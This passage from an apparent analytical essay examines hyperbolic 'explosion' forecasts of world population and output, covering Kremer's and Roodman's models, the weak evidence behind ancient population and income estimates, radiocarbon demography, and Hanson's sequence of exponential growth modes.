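Over longer periods, the forecast date has moved later. Taagepera finds that population estimates from 400 to 1900 point to an explosion in 1980, whereas fits published between 1958 and 1979 gave dates from 2005 to 2027. He thinks those dates were too late because the fits included data from after 1900, when growth was already beginning to fall behind the old curve. For GWP, Roodman's statistical model gives a median explosion year of 2031 with data up to 2000, or 2022 with a different series compiled by the economist Brad De Long. With data up to 2019,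 the median is 2047, which is 28 years after the data end, compared with 31 years for the 2031 forecast.

A short calculation shows why. Let g* be the growth rate that the hyperbolic equation assigns to the economy at its present size. The time left is then 1/(B·g*), where B is again the scale exponent. If actual growth is g, the wait shrinks by g/g* years for every year that passes, so the explosion date itself moves back by

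1 − g/g* years per year

When actual growth matches the rate the equation requires (g*), the predicted date of the explosion doesn't change. When growth is half of g*, the date moves six months later each year. If growth then holds steady and the equation's constants stay the same, g* keeps rising, so the predicted time remaining keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

If we keep the 1960 equation's constants and restart it from today's population of 8.3 billion, it puts the explosion 22 years away, in 2049. The equation also requires a population of that size to be growing at about 4.5% a year. Actual growth is around 1%, so the predicted date now moves more than nine months later each year. Restarting from the current growth rate instead would put the explosion about a century away. The gap between the two estimates is another sign that the equation no longer describes population growth.

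For GWP, a B of 0.55 and a wait of about 30 years imply a g* of around 6%. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7% a year. Given these figures, the date should have moved about eight years later. The other eight years presumably come from refitting the model, since two decades of slower-than-expected growth also change the estimates of its constants.

### Dates that remain open

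Some explosion dates are still in the future, but we can check them against current growth. A hyperbola with exponent k on the years left implies that today's growth rate is k divided by the years left, which can be compared with the actual rate. The table makes this comparison for four dates. One is 2032, the end of the original 5.5-year margin. Another is around 2100. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explainer, notes that a curve exploding around then, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits the historical population data reasonably well.

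| Curve | Explosion date | Growth required at the end of 2026 | Recent actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, upper margin of the 1960 forecast | 2032 | 18% | about 1% |
| Population, Johansen and Sornette's fit with the date set at 2050 | 2050 | 4.9% | about 1% |
| Population, *End of the world in 2026?* | about 2100 | 1.6% | about 1% |
| GWP, Roodman's median | 2047 | about 9% | 3.6% (2010–2019) |

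The forecasts of accelerating population growth have already failed, since even the mildest requires a growth rate that is well above the actual one and keeps rising. Taagepera's leveling-off curve could still prove correct. It gives 8.9 billion people for 2040 and 9.3 billion for 2050, with a ceiling that is uncertain by 0.6 billion in either direction. A population above 10.8 billion, the top of that range, would contradict the forecast, as would a lasting decline, because the curve never turns down.

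Johansen and Sornette's forecast for 2052 is harder to score if it is read as predicting a change of regime. The new regime could be collapse, a steady state or another acceleration, and they counted a slowdown eighty years before 2052 as part of the transition. Unless someone specifies in advance what has to change and how abruptly, almost any course of events this century would fit the forecast.

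Roodman's 2047 is a median, so passing that year without an explosion would not by itself refute the model. Growth rates before then are a better test. On a hyperbola with a B of 0.55 that explodes in 2047, growth reaches 15% a year around 2035 and passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, around 2041. If the world economy is still growing at 3% or 4% in the mid-2030s, GWP will be far below the middle of the range that the model gave in 2019. A fair rule would fix a year and a low percentile of that range now, and count the forecast as a miss if GWP comes in below it. Refitting the model each time and reporting a later median would make a miss impossible.

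## Statistical models of growth from one observation to the next

A stronger method than fitting a curve against time is to predict growth over each interval between two estimates, using only the level at the start of the interval. For example, world population grew from about 265 million in 1000 CE to 320 million in 1100, or 0.19% a year, and the test is whether the model predicts about that rate for a population of 265 million. A single plague can put many later estimates off a curve fitted against time. With the interval method, the next prediction starts from the reduced population, so the loss counts only once. Researchers also don't have to choose an explosion date in advance, because it follows from the estimated equation.

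Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) applied this method to a million years of world population. Roodman later developed it into a model of gross world product that treats history as partly random.

### From subsistence to a growth equation

The loop between people and ideas gives a scale exponent of 1 − aβ if twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. Kremer also derived a general version without that assumption. Let N be population and μ (mu) be land's share of production, called a in the simpler formula. As before, income stays at subsistence only if technology, A, remains proportional to N^μ, so technology's growth rate is μ times population's.

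Everyone is a potential inventor in this theory, so population takes the place of research effort in the equation for new ideas:

dA/dt = c·N^λ·A^φ

Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate, c·N^λ·A^(φ−1). Putting N^μ in place of A, and dividing by μ to get from technology growth to population growth, leaves

population growth rate = constant × N^(λ − μ(1 − φ))

The scale exponent is therefore

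B = λ − μ(1 − φ)

The first term is the benefit of having more inventors. The second is the drag from ideas getting harder to find, which is small when land's share is small, because a slight improvement in technology then supports many more people. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology however advanced it already is. B is then 2/3 if land's share is a third, and 0.9 if it is a tenth. Since 1 − φ equals λβ, B also equals λ(1 − μβ), so duplicated research, which lowers λ, weakens the acceleration but cannot eliminate it.

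An estimate of B does not determine λ and φ separately. With land's share at a third, a λ of 0 and a φ of 4 also give a B of 1, but then technological growth would depend only on the level of technology and not on population. Kremer rules this out with modern evidence. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which with a φ of 4 would have raised its growth rate eightfold, but no such rise occurred.

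Kremer then combines a B of 1 with modern growth rates of 2% a year for technology and 1% for population, and obtains a λ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4. These imply a β of 0.5, far below the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues give for the United States in the published version of their study. Much of the gap arises because Kremer measures research effort by the whole population, while Bloom and colleagues measure it by spending on research, which has grown several times as fast.

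Kremer expected the equation to stop holding at some point. In a fuller version of his theory, population takes time to respond to income. Technology eventually improves faster than population can adjust, so income rises above subsistence, and past a certain income families have fewer children. The theory therefore predicts that population growth will stop accelerating, which is why he also ran his regressions without the most recent decades.

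### The regressions on population

Kremer's data cover 37 periods from 1,000,000 BCE to 1990. His simplest regression relates the growth rate in each period to the population at its start. Each additional billion people is associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, with a standard error of 0.03, and the line passes almost exactly through the origin. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, the slope would have been zero. The calendar year barely predicts growth.

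Kremer then estimated the exponent, B, from the data. He gave longer periods more weight because random fluctuations tend to average out over time. His estimate was 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. When he dropped the periods beginning in 1970 and 1980, in which population growth had started to slow, it rose to 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Without weights, B was 1.43 in the full sample and 0.91 in the shorter one. Kremer advises treating all four estimates with caution, because a wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

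He also examined the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted growth. If the equation holds, they should not drift away from zero indefinitely, and his test narrowly rules out such drift at the 1% level. They should also be smaller for longer periods, and they are.

Kremer also tested whether the relationship had changed over time. He found a break in 1970 in the unweighted regression but little sign of one in the weighted regression. The weighted test was unlikely to detect a break there, because only two decades of data follow 1970 and a decade gets little weight compared with periods of centuries. For 1800, around the start of the Industrial Revolution, he found no break in the full sample but found one when the sample stopped in 1960. The recent slowdown may have offset some of the earlier acceleration in the full sample.

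A more serious problem is that neighboring residuals resemble each other. The Durbin-Watson statistic is about 2 when neighboring residuals are unrelated and lower when they are similar. It is below 0.9 in the two weighted regressions. The usual formula for standard errors assumes unrelated residuals, so the standard errors of 0.08 and 0.11 probably understate the uncertainty in B. Kremer suggests that a change in the relationship around 200 BCE could explain the low statistics, but such a change would also mean that one equation does not describe the whole record.

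### Shocks that carry forward

Roodman objects instead to how Kremer's regressions handle chance. They predict growth over a period and then add a random error at the end. But in an accelerating economy, a shock early in the period also affects growth for the rest of it, because the shock changes the size of the economy, and a larger economy grows faster.

The effect can be large. Suppose an economy is growing at 2% a year with a B of 1, which puts it 50 years from the explosion. Without shocks, it reaches 5 times its initial size after 40 years. If a shock makes it 10% larger at the start, it reaches 9.2 times the original size, and if a shock makes it 10% smaller, it reaches 3.2 times. The positive shock adds 4.2 to the final multiple, while the equally large negative shock subtracts only 1.8. Errors over long periods should therefore be lopsided, with a few extremely high outcomes, whereas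 Kremer's method assumes that they are symmetrical.

Kremer's rule is also inconsistent across periods of different lengths. Applying it to two successive five-year periods does not produce the same distribution as applying it once to ten years. His data mix decades, centuries and one period of 700,000 years. Kremer was aware of the difficulty and says in a footnote that randomness would affect the expected path of population.

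To find out how much this matters, Roodman simulated histories with a known B of 0.552 and applied both methods to them. Kremer's method overestimated B by only 0.02 on average, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's. The simulations assume that Roodman's model is correct, which favors his method. Even so, they suggest that the flaw in Kremer's regressions reduces the precision of the estimates more than it biases them.

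Roodman's model gives a B of 0.56 for population, about half of Kremer's 1.03, and a bias of 0.02 is too small to explain the difference. Roodman's series starts later, in 10,000 BCE, and runs to 2019, so it includes more of the slowdown. The two also differ in their assumptions about shocks to growth. In Kremer's regressions, the typical shock is equally large in ancient and modern times for periods of the same length, while in Roodman's model it increases with the size of the economy. Such choices evidently change the estimated exponent by much more than its standard error indicates.

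### Growth as a random process

Roodman's solution was to write an equation for each instant and let randomness accumulate continuously. His paper dates from 2020 and has been on the preprint server arXiv since May 2026. In Roodman's notation, with Y for GWP, the model is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The left side is the change in GWP over a very short time, dt. The term s·Y^(1+B) is the hyperbolic growth of earlier models, which comes from investing output in the things that produce more output. The term δ·Y allows for steady losses, such as forgotten skills or worn-out equipment, when δ (delta) is negative. In the last term, dW is a tiny random step, up or down, and σ (sigma) sets how strongly such steps affect GWP. Because the steps add up consistently, one equation can describe both the 5,000 years between the first two observations and the nine years between the last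 two.

The square root makes the model solvable. On a simple hyperbola, Y^(−B) falls in a straight line. With this random term, Y^(−B) instead follows a process that economists already use to model interest rates, and there are exact formulas for its probabilities. Roodman could therefore calculate how probable each GWP figure was, given the one before it, and search for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole series most probable. But B now controls both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, which Roodman warns may misrepresent how random economic history has been.

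### Estimates from four samples

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. They start in either 1,000,000 or 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 they use either every year or one observation per decade plus 2019. Standard errors are in brackets, and the last two columns are calculated from GWP in 2019.

| Sample | Observations | B | Median explosion year | Probability of no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
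| From 1,000,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 100 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 5 × 10^−139 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 38 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 7 × 10^−44 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 97 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 4 × 10^−154 |
| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 35 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 8 × 10^−70 |

He mildly prefers the last sample. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when technology probably spread very differently. Using one observation per decade reduces the influence of business cycles. A boom year tends to precede a slower one, and in annual data this could look like evidence that a larger economy grows more slowly.

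These are reasonable grounds, but the choice has a large effect. For the series starting in 10,000 BCE, switching from annual to ten-year data moves the median explosion year from 2073 to 2047, more than three times the stated standard error of eight years. Roodman notes that if the model were correct, the spacing of observations would need no adjustment. The large effect of spacing suggests that the model describes short-term growth poorly.

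In all four samples, B is many standard errors above zero but well below 1. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an online essay, mostly examines Kremer's claim that growth rises in proportion to size. In a comment on the essay, Roodman argues that the important question is whether B exceeds zero. Mathematically, any positive B does make the modeled quantity reach infinity at a finite date, but at a given growth rate, a lower B makes that date later.

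The probability of about 10^−69 that GWP never explodes is almost no guide to the chance that growth will stay moderate, because the fitted equation does not allow growth to settle at a steady rate, as most economists expect it to. Under the equation, GWP either explodes eventually or decays toward zero, and without shocks it decays only if it is below about $69 million a year. GWP in 2019 was roughly a million times larger, so only an almost inconceivable run of disasters could prevent the explosion.

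By the same calculation, in the full sample with annual data, an economy starting from the GWP of 1,000,000 BCE has a 98% chance of never exploding. Roodman offers two possible explanations for this strange result. One is that humanity was very lucky, and that no one would be here to write about it otherwise. The other is that the model is substantially incomplete, which he says is surely true.

### How well the model fits

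Roodman ran 10,000 simulations of the model fitted to the preferred sample, starting from the GWP of 10,000 BCE, and actual GWP mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This counts in the model's favor, but less than it would if he had not chosen the model's constants to match the same data. The simulations also vary enormously. In a smaller set of twenty, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE.

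A more demanding check is to test the model on each observation separately. The model predicts a range for each GWP figure from the previous one, and the actual figure falls at some percentile of that range. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high percentile should be as likely after a low one as after another high one.

Roodman found that both samples with annual data fail the tests of evenness and independence. The samples with one observation per decade pass the test of evenness, though he cautions that they may pass only because they have too few observations to reveal a problem. They fail the test of independence. In the preferred sample, percentiles this strongly related would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The percentiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall with every observation from 1960 onward.

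Those percentiles come from a model fitted to the whole series, including the years being checked, so Roodman also refitted the model using only the data available before each observation. Fitted to GWP up to 1700, the model puts the actual figure for 1820 at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them include the earlier part of the industrial takeoff. The chance of three independent observations all falling above the 90th percentile is one in a thousand. Observations since 1960 fall at low percentiles, and Roodman takes the four since 1990 as clear evidence that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implied.

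The model does much worse with income per person. Roodman estimates a B of 1.70 for world income per person and 0.95 for income per person in France, his proxy for the most advanced economies. When he starts either model from the income of 10,000 BCE, the median predicted explosion comes before 6600 BCE. He did not expect a good fit, because income per person depends on both output and population, so its growth does not depend only on its own level.

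The forecasts from 2019 also conflict with one another. The median explosion year is 2028 for income per person, 2047 for GWP and 2175 for population. GWP is population multiplied by income per person, so if income per person became infinite in 2028, GWP would too. The three models cannot all describe the same economy well, and the differences between them give some idea of how much the forecast depends on which series a researcher chooses.

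Roodman also compares his model with a version in which s is zero, so that the expected growth rate is the same at every size. He decisively rejects this version in all four samples, but it assumes that the economy had the same expected growth rate in 10,000 BCE as in 2019, which hardly anyone believes. The test shows that growth sped up, but not that it did so continuously, because it does not compare the model with a history in which growth jumped a few times and was otherwise steady.

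### A rough check against present growth

A simple calculation shows how far the preferred estimate is from current experience. It ignores shocks and the very small δ, so it is only a deterministic approximation. On a hyperbola, the time left is 1/(B·g), where g is the growth rate on the curve. The median explosion is 28 years after 2019, and B is 0.55, so

g = 1/(0.55 × 28) ≈ 6.5% a year

Putting the 2019 level of GWP directly into the fitted equation gives a similar growth rate, about 7%. In Roodman's data, actual growth was 2.9% in 2019 and averaged 3.6% a year from 2010. The model's forecast therefore starts from about twice the actual growth rate.

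The random term helps explain how the model can fit the series closely and still miss by this much. With Roodman's estimates of B and σ, the typical random variation in yearly growth at the 2019 level of GWP is about 10 percentage points. Since 1950, yearly growth in his data has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. The model allows for far more variation than the modern economy has had because its shocks must grow along with GWP.

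Over nine years, variation of that size still leaves average growth uncertain by about 3 percentage points, roughly the gap between 6.5% and 3.6%. Under the equation, one slow decade can therefore be due to chance, and growth should return to the curve afterward. Chance is a poor explanation for consecutive slow decades, which is the pattern the failed test of independence detects.

### Instability and the limits of resources

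Roodman presents the 2047 estimate as an outside view, a forecast based on how often large changes have happened in the past, to be weighed against the specific reasons for expecting growth of 2.5% or less this century. He does not predict that output will become infinite that year. Growth could rise far above its present rate, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy could collapse. Roodman takes the projections as a hint that a model of the very long run cannot be both realistic and stable.

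The argument for instability comes from theory as well as data. Standard growth models reach steady growth because they assume an important input, usually technology or the labor force, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. Roodman shows that if output can be invested in every input, steady growth requires the model's parameters to balance exactly, and otherwise the economy explodes or decays.

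Making ideas harder to find does not easily remove this instability. Roodman measures the effect of existing technology on research on a scale where negative values mean that progress gets harder. In his example economy, the instability disappears only below about −9, while data for the United States give −3. However, this conclusion depends on population growing when output grows, which no longer happens in rich countries. If labor stops responding to output, it becomes one of the outside inputs that can hold growth steady.

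Roodman regards the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves something out. For example, new ideas take time to spread, and this delay alone would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. People would also change how much they invest as growth sped up, whereas the model keeps investment shares fixed. Production also uses energy and natural resources, which are limited on Earth.

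He tests the effect of resources by adding them to the four changing inputs of his simulated economy. The stock of resources starts out plentiful and renews itself by 0.1% a year, while production uses it up in proportion to output. The economy stays small for a long time while resources slowly build up, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier than it would with a fixed stock. But as output begins to explode, it depletes resources much faster than they can recover. Output depends on all five inputs multiplied together, so output collapses toward zero along with resources.

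Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, not least because people in the simulation keep using resources at the same rate per unit of output until almost nothing is left, without trying to conserve them or find substitutes. The rates of renewal and depletion are illustrative, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is or when it might come. But it shows that adding one input to the same kind of model can produce a long acceleration and a sudden takeoff in which output stays finite throughout, which answers the objection that accelerating models must be wrong because they predict infinite output.

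## How the ancient figures were made

The models described so far take the historical estimates as given. Most population estimates for the years before 1500 come from two works, a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey and a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The output estimates come mainly from Angus Maddison and Brad De Long, who relied heavily on the same population figures.

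### Population before censuses

Deevey estimated ancient populations by multiplying the area people inhabited by a guess at population density. For 300,000 BCE, 85 million square kilometers at 0.012 people per square kilometer gives about a million people. He put the population at 125,000 in 1,000,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Roodman kept these figures, as Kremer had, because newer ones seemed no better. One alternative estimate, from 1984, is half a million, but the area and density given for it multiply to nearly 10 million.

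For population figures from 10,000 BCE on, Kremer and Roodman rely on McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. China and Rome held censuses in ancient times, as Roodman notes in his essay for Open Philanthropy, but most countries had none until the nineteenth century. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged the gaps and admitted that they had sometimes, though "not often," pulled figures out of the sky.

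The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how they filled those gaps:

- They worked backward from the earliest official census.
- They gave the same growth to countries they considered similar. About a third of countries share a single growth figure for the years 1 to 1000, and Afghanistan has half the population of Iran in every year before 1900.
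- They inferred population from the kind of economy they thought a country had.
- They preferred world totals that lay on a smoothly rising curve.

Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who use the atlas to compare countries, often after splitting its regional totals into modern states. Models of world growth don't need country-level figures. They are also little affected by the atlas's rounding, which is only to the nearest 5 million for populations between 100 million and a billion. But the lack of evidence behind the totals is a problem for both kinds of research.

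The evidence is weakest for the earliest figures. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concluded that Kremer's estimates from 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. For 4000 to 500 BCE, the US Census Bureau's comparison table, *Historical Estimates of World Population*, lists only McEvedy and Jones as a source. Their totals at thousand-year intervals are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, so population roughly doubles each time. Such a regular pattern looks more like an assumption about growth than a set of separate estimates.

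### Why the sources agree

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) remarked that his choice of population series hardly mattered because nearly all of them were close together. He added that this did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same". Roodman explains that authors copied or adjusted earlier figures, and McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their totals agreed with earlier ones largely because of how they had constructed them.

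The same thing happened with more recent centuries. Caldwell and Schindlmayr's *Historical Population Estimates* (2002) traces the consensus on growth after 1650 to Walter Willcox, who particularly wanted to show that European expansion had raised world population in the seventeenth century.

Roodman reports that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%. For 1 CE, however, the estimates in the Census Bureau's table range from 170 million to 400 million. The lowest is from McEvedy and Jones, who defended it partly by arguing that it fitted an exponentially rising curve better.

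### One uncertain figure

The population figure chosen for 1 CE affects whether growth appears to have sped up before 1500. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, and Kremer's series has 425 million in 1500. The table keeps those two figures fixed and changes only the one for 1 CE.

| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Source of the figure | Growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE (% a year) | Growth, 1 to 1500 CE (% a year) |
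|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | McEvedy and Jones | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 231 | Maddison | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 255 | Jean-Noël Biraben | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 400 | Top of the Census Bureau's range | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Growth rises by more than half with 170 million people but falls with 255 million, which is 1.5 times as many. The two rates are equal at about 231 million, which is also Maddison's estimate. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who otherwise disagreed with much of Garfinkel's essay, accepted that an error of this size would eliminate the acceleration and thought that real errors could easily be larger.

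The figure for 10,000 BCE is even less certain, with a range of 1 to 10 million, but it matters less. Because the growth is spread over ten thousand years, that tenfold range only moves the first growth rate between 0.051% and 0.028% a year, still below 0.061%. The later acceleration is much larger, with population in Kremer's series growing by 0.34% a year from 1500 to 1900, several times faster than any rate in the table.

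### Income derived from population

To get from population to GWP, researchers need income per person. Many of Maddison's early income estimates also rest on assumptions. According to De Long, Maddison assumed that income in Asia and Africa did not change between 1500 and 1820. His work is still the standard source. Our World in Data's world GDP series, updated in July 2026, uses his database for its early figures.

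De Long wanted a series that went back a million years. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. If people in earlier times also had more surviving children when they were better off, he could run the relationship in reverse and infer income from population growth:

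income per person ≈ $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

The $340 is the income his table gives when population is barely growing. For 1500, he used a smoothed population growth rate of about 0.15%, which gives $512.

De Long then made a second adjustment to account for entirely new products, which standard statistics ignore when they value past output at recent prices. He estimated that three-quarters of world spending went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, which would mean that the variety of goods had quadrupled. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times variety, so he multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. This raises GWP growth between 1800 and 2000 from 2.1% to 2.8% a year. He also published a series without this adjustment, and AI Impacts used that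 series for its growth trend.

Roodman rejects both steps. The relationship between income and population growth comes from a period when incomes were pulling away from subsistence, and it may not hold for the long period when population growth kept incomes near subsistence. The method also matches Maddison's later estimates poorly. De Long has income rising substantially between the years 1 and 1000 and then only slightly by 1500, while Maddison has it falling slightly and then rising by a quarter. Roodman also points out that the variety and quality of goods improved between 800 and 1800, so counting such gains only after 1800 exaggerates the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution. When De Long reprinted the paper for Equitable Growth in 2014, he wrote that his thinking on many of the issues had changed.

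Roodman's replacement also derives income from population. He sets income at $400 in 10,000 BCE and earlier, uses Maddison's values from 1 CE on, and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rises in proportion to population on a logarithmic scale. Before 1 CE, each doubling of population therefore multiplies GWP by about 2.06. The rule also makes income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although, as Roodman acknowledges, historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

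### Circular evidence

De Long used a link between income and population growth to create his pre-1820 data, so any test for that link in those data would find it. Roodman's equation does not test for the link directly, but his ancient GWP figures contain almost no information beyond population. His estimates of the scale exponent, 0.55 for GWP and 0.56 for population, therefore only weakly confirm each other.

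The population figures have a similar problem. Maddison preferred McEvedy and Jones's estimates for Africa because they assumed more dynamic growth there, but according to Guinnane, none of the three offered independent evidence about the African economy. Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation that where McEvedy and Jones guessed population from economic conditions, a researcher who uses population to measure economic growth just gets back what they assumed about the economy.

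Circularity does not always bias the data toward acceleration. An atlas built entirely on constant growth rates would make ancient growth look exponential. But McEvedy and Jones's preference for a smooth curve led them to a low figure for 1 CE, which produces the acceleration in the table.

### Roodman's tests for errors in the data

Roodman took error margins from HYDE, a database of historical population and land use built for climate modeling. The margins are 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE, and HYDE's compilers do not say how likely the true figures are to fall within them. He first gave uncertain observations less weight, so that the oldest count about a third as much as modern ones. He then shifted the whole GWP series up and down. The upward shift multiplies GWP by 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, 2.1 in 1 CE and 1.01 in 2000, and the downward shift divides it by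 the same factors.

The results changed little. The original estimates were a scale exponent of 0.55 and a median explosion year of 2047. Raising the figures gave 0.62 and 2043, and lowering them gave 0.49 and 2050.

This is a reasonable test of whether historians have consistently overestimated or underestimated the ancient economy. It does not test for errors that differ from one date to the next, because it never raises one figure while lowering the next. In Kremer's series, population grows from 150 million in 200 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE, or 0.06% a year. If the first figure is correct but the true population in 1 CE was 1.5 times Kremer's figure, growth over those two centuries was 0.27% a year, and growth over the next thousand years was close to zero. One could test for such errors by drawing a separate random error for each date, refitting the model, and repeating this many times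 to see how much the estimates vary.

Random errors would probably lower the estimated exponent. If a figure is too high, the economy looks too large at that date and its later growth looks too slow. Shared estimation habits, such as a preference for smooth curves, are a greater concern because they can push many figures toward the same pattern.

When Roodman switched to De Long's series, the exponent for data up to 2000 fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Both series rely on McEvedy and Jones for most of the ancient population figures, so the comparison mainly tests how income is treated.

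### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeology offers evidence that does not depend on the atlas. In 1987 John Rick proposed using the number of radiocarbon dates from a region to track its population, assuming that more people leave more sites, which yield more dates (*Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP*, 2023). Each date is a range of probable calendar years, so researchers add up the probabilities for all the dates and use the resulting curve to estimate relative population. The curve can mislead because older remains are more likely to have decayed, archaeologists study some places and periods more than others, and converting radiocarbon ages to calendar years creates artificial bumps.

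Garfinkel examined several of these datasets while building his case that growth sped up in a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution. Many show isolated bursts of growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. Average growth in that period may have been about as fast as growth from 1 to 1500 CE is usually estimated to be, which would mean that growth sped up little between the two periods. He considered the best-grounded data at least weakly in tension with the idea that growth rises in proportion to size.

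In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly found that the world's population grew 0.04% a year during most of the last 12,000 years, and that societies adopting farming grew at the same rate as foragers of the same period. This almost exactly matches the constant rate in the table for a population of 231 million in 1 CE. But an average over thousands of years can hide large changes. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* used the proportion of young skeletons in cemeteries as a separate measure and found about 720 years of growth after farming arrived, followed by nearly a thousand years of relative stability. The cemetery and radiocarbon trends were correlated, which gives some support to estimating population trends by counting radiocarbon dates.

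Christiano doubted that radiocarbon counts could track changes in growth when people were also changing how they lived and what they made. Farmers may leave more datable material than the same number of nomads, so a change in lifestyle could look like a population boom.

The counts also miss short-term changes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, note that anthropologists have recorded growth of 1% to 3% a year among many modern foragers, while most radiocarbon estimates for ancient ones are below 0.2%. To find out why, they simulated populations that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from them and added realistic dating errors. The resulting curve showed only the long-term average. This is less of a problem for models of growth over millennia, which use that average. But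 Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that for foragers the average mostly reflects how much food the environment provides, whereas in the growth models it results from new ideas.

More recent work has found some acceleration. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, studied radiocarbon dates from eight regions and found that during expansions, growth rates rose with population before falling again. The expansions came in waves, ten in Europe and five in Australia. The researchers fitted the equation

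growth rate = R − c·x − w/x

where x is population, R is the maximum growth rate, c measures competition and w measures how much people need to cooperate to overcome natural hazards. As population rises, the last term shrinks and growth speeds up, until competition slows it again. Growth can never exceed R, so the equation does not lead to an explosion. The result is also weaker evidence of cooperation than it appears, because any smooth rise from one stable level to another begins with growth speeding up and ends with it slowing down. Lima and colleagues had selected periods of expansion and averaged the data over 200 years, which makes smooth rises more likely. They call the analysis exploratory.

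Researchers continue to use radiocarbon counts despite these doubts. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* (2025), a study of the central Andes, notes that the method has almost as many critics as users, but that no other measure is as readily available across so many places and periods. The statistical methods have also improved. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) introduced a way to estimate growth rates and their uncertainty, even from relatively few dates. Applied to the Japanese island of Kyushu, it found a marked change in growth about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming. The method accounts for the limited number of dates and their conversion to calendar years, but it cannot by itself distinguish a growing population from one that began to leave behind more datable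 material.

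## One continuous acceleration or a few separate jumps

The ancient figures are too uncertain to show whether growth sped up gradually before 1500. The growth rate may instead have stayed roughly constant for long periods and jumped a few times, first with farming and later with industry. The two accounts fit many of the same facts but suggest different expectations about the future.

### Hanson's growth modes

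The economist Robin Hanson turned the idea of jumps into an equation. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, treats world output as a sum of quantities that each grow exponentially:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + c₃·2^(t/T₃) + …

Each term is a growth mode, T is its doubling time, and c sets its size. A fast mode that starts very small has almost no effect on the total for a long time. Once it becomes the largest term, the economy grows at about its rate.

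A plain sum makes every transition fairly sharp. Hanson therefore also tried a more flexible formula, known as a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination, for joining an old mode x to a new mode y:

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). As y overtakes x, this weight shifts quickly if a is large and very slowly if a is near zero.

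Hanson fitted both versions to 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, minimizing squared errors in logarithms. Most come from De Long's preferred series, which includes the adjustment for new products that Roodman rejects.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Became largest | Doubling time, CES | Became largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
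| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.8% for the plain sum and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The plain sum needs its unnamed mode only because the industrial transition was too gradual for three terms to fit. In the CES version, the parameter *a* is 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farming and hunting competing for the same land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other.

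With these values, the industrial mode's weight takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, in a transition centered on 2020. This implies world growth of about 5.7% a year by 2020 and 8% by 2100, even if no new mode appears. Actual growth averaged 3.6% a year in the 2010s on Roodman's figures. Counting new products as De Long does would raise that somewhat, but Hanson's preferred version still implies an acceleration that has not been visible so far.

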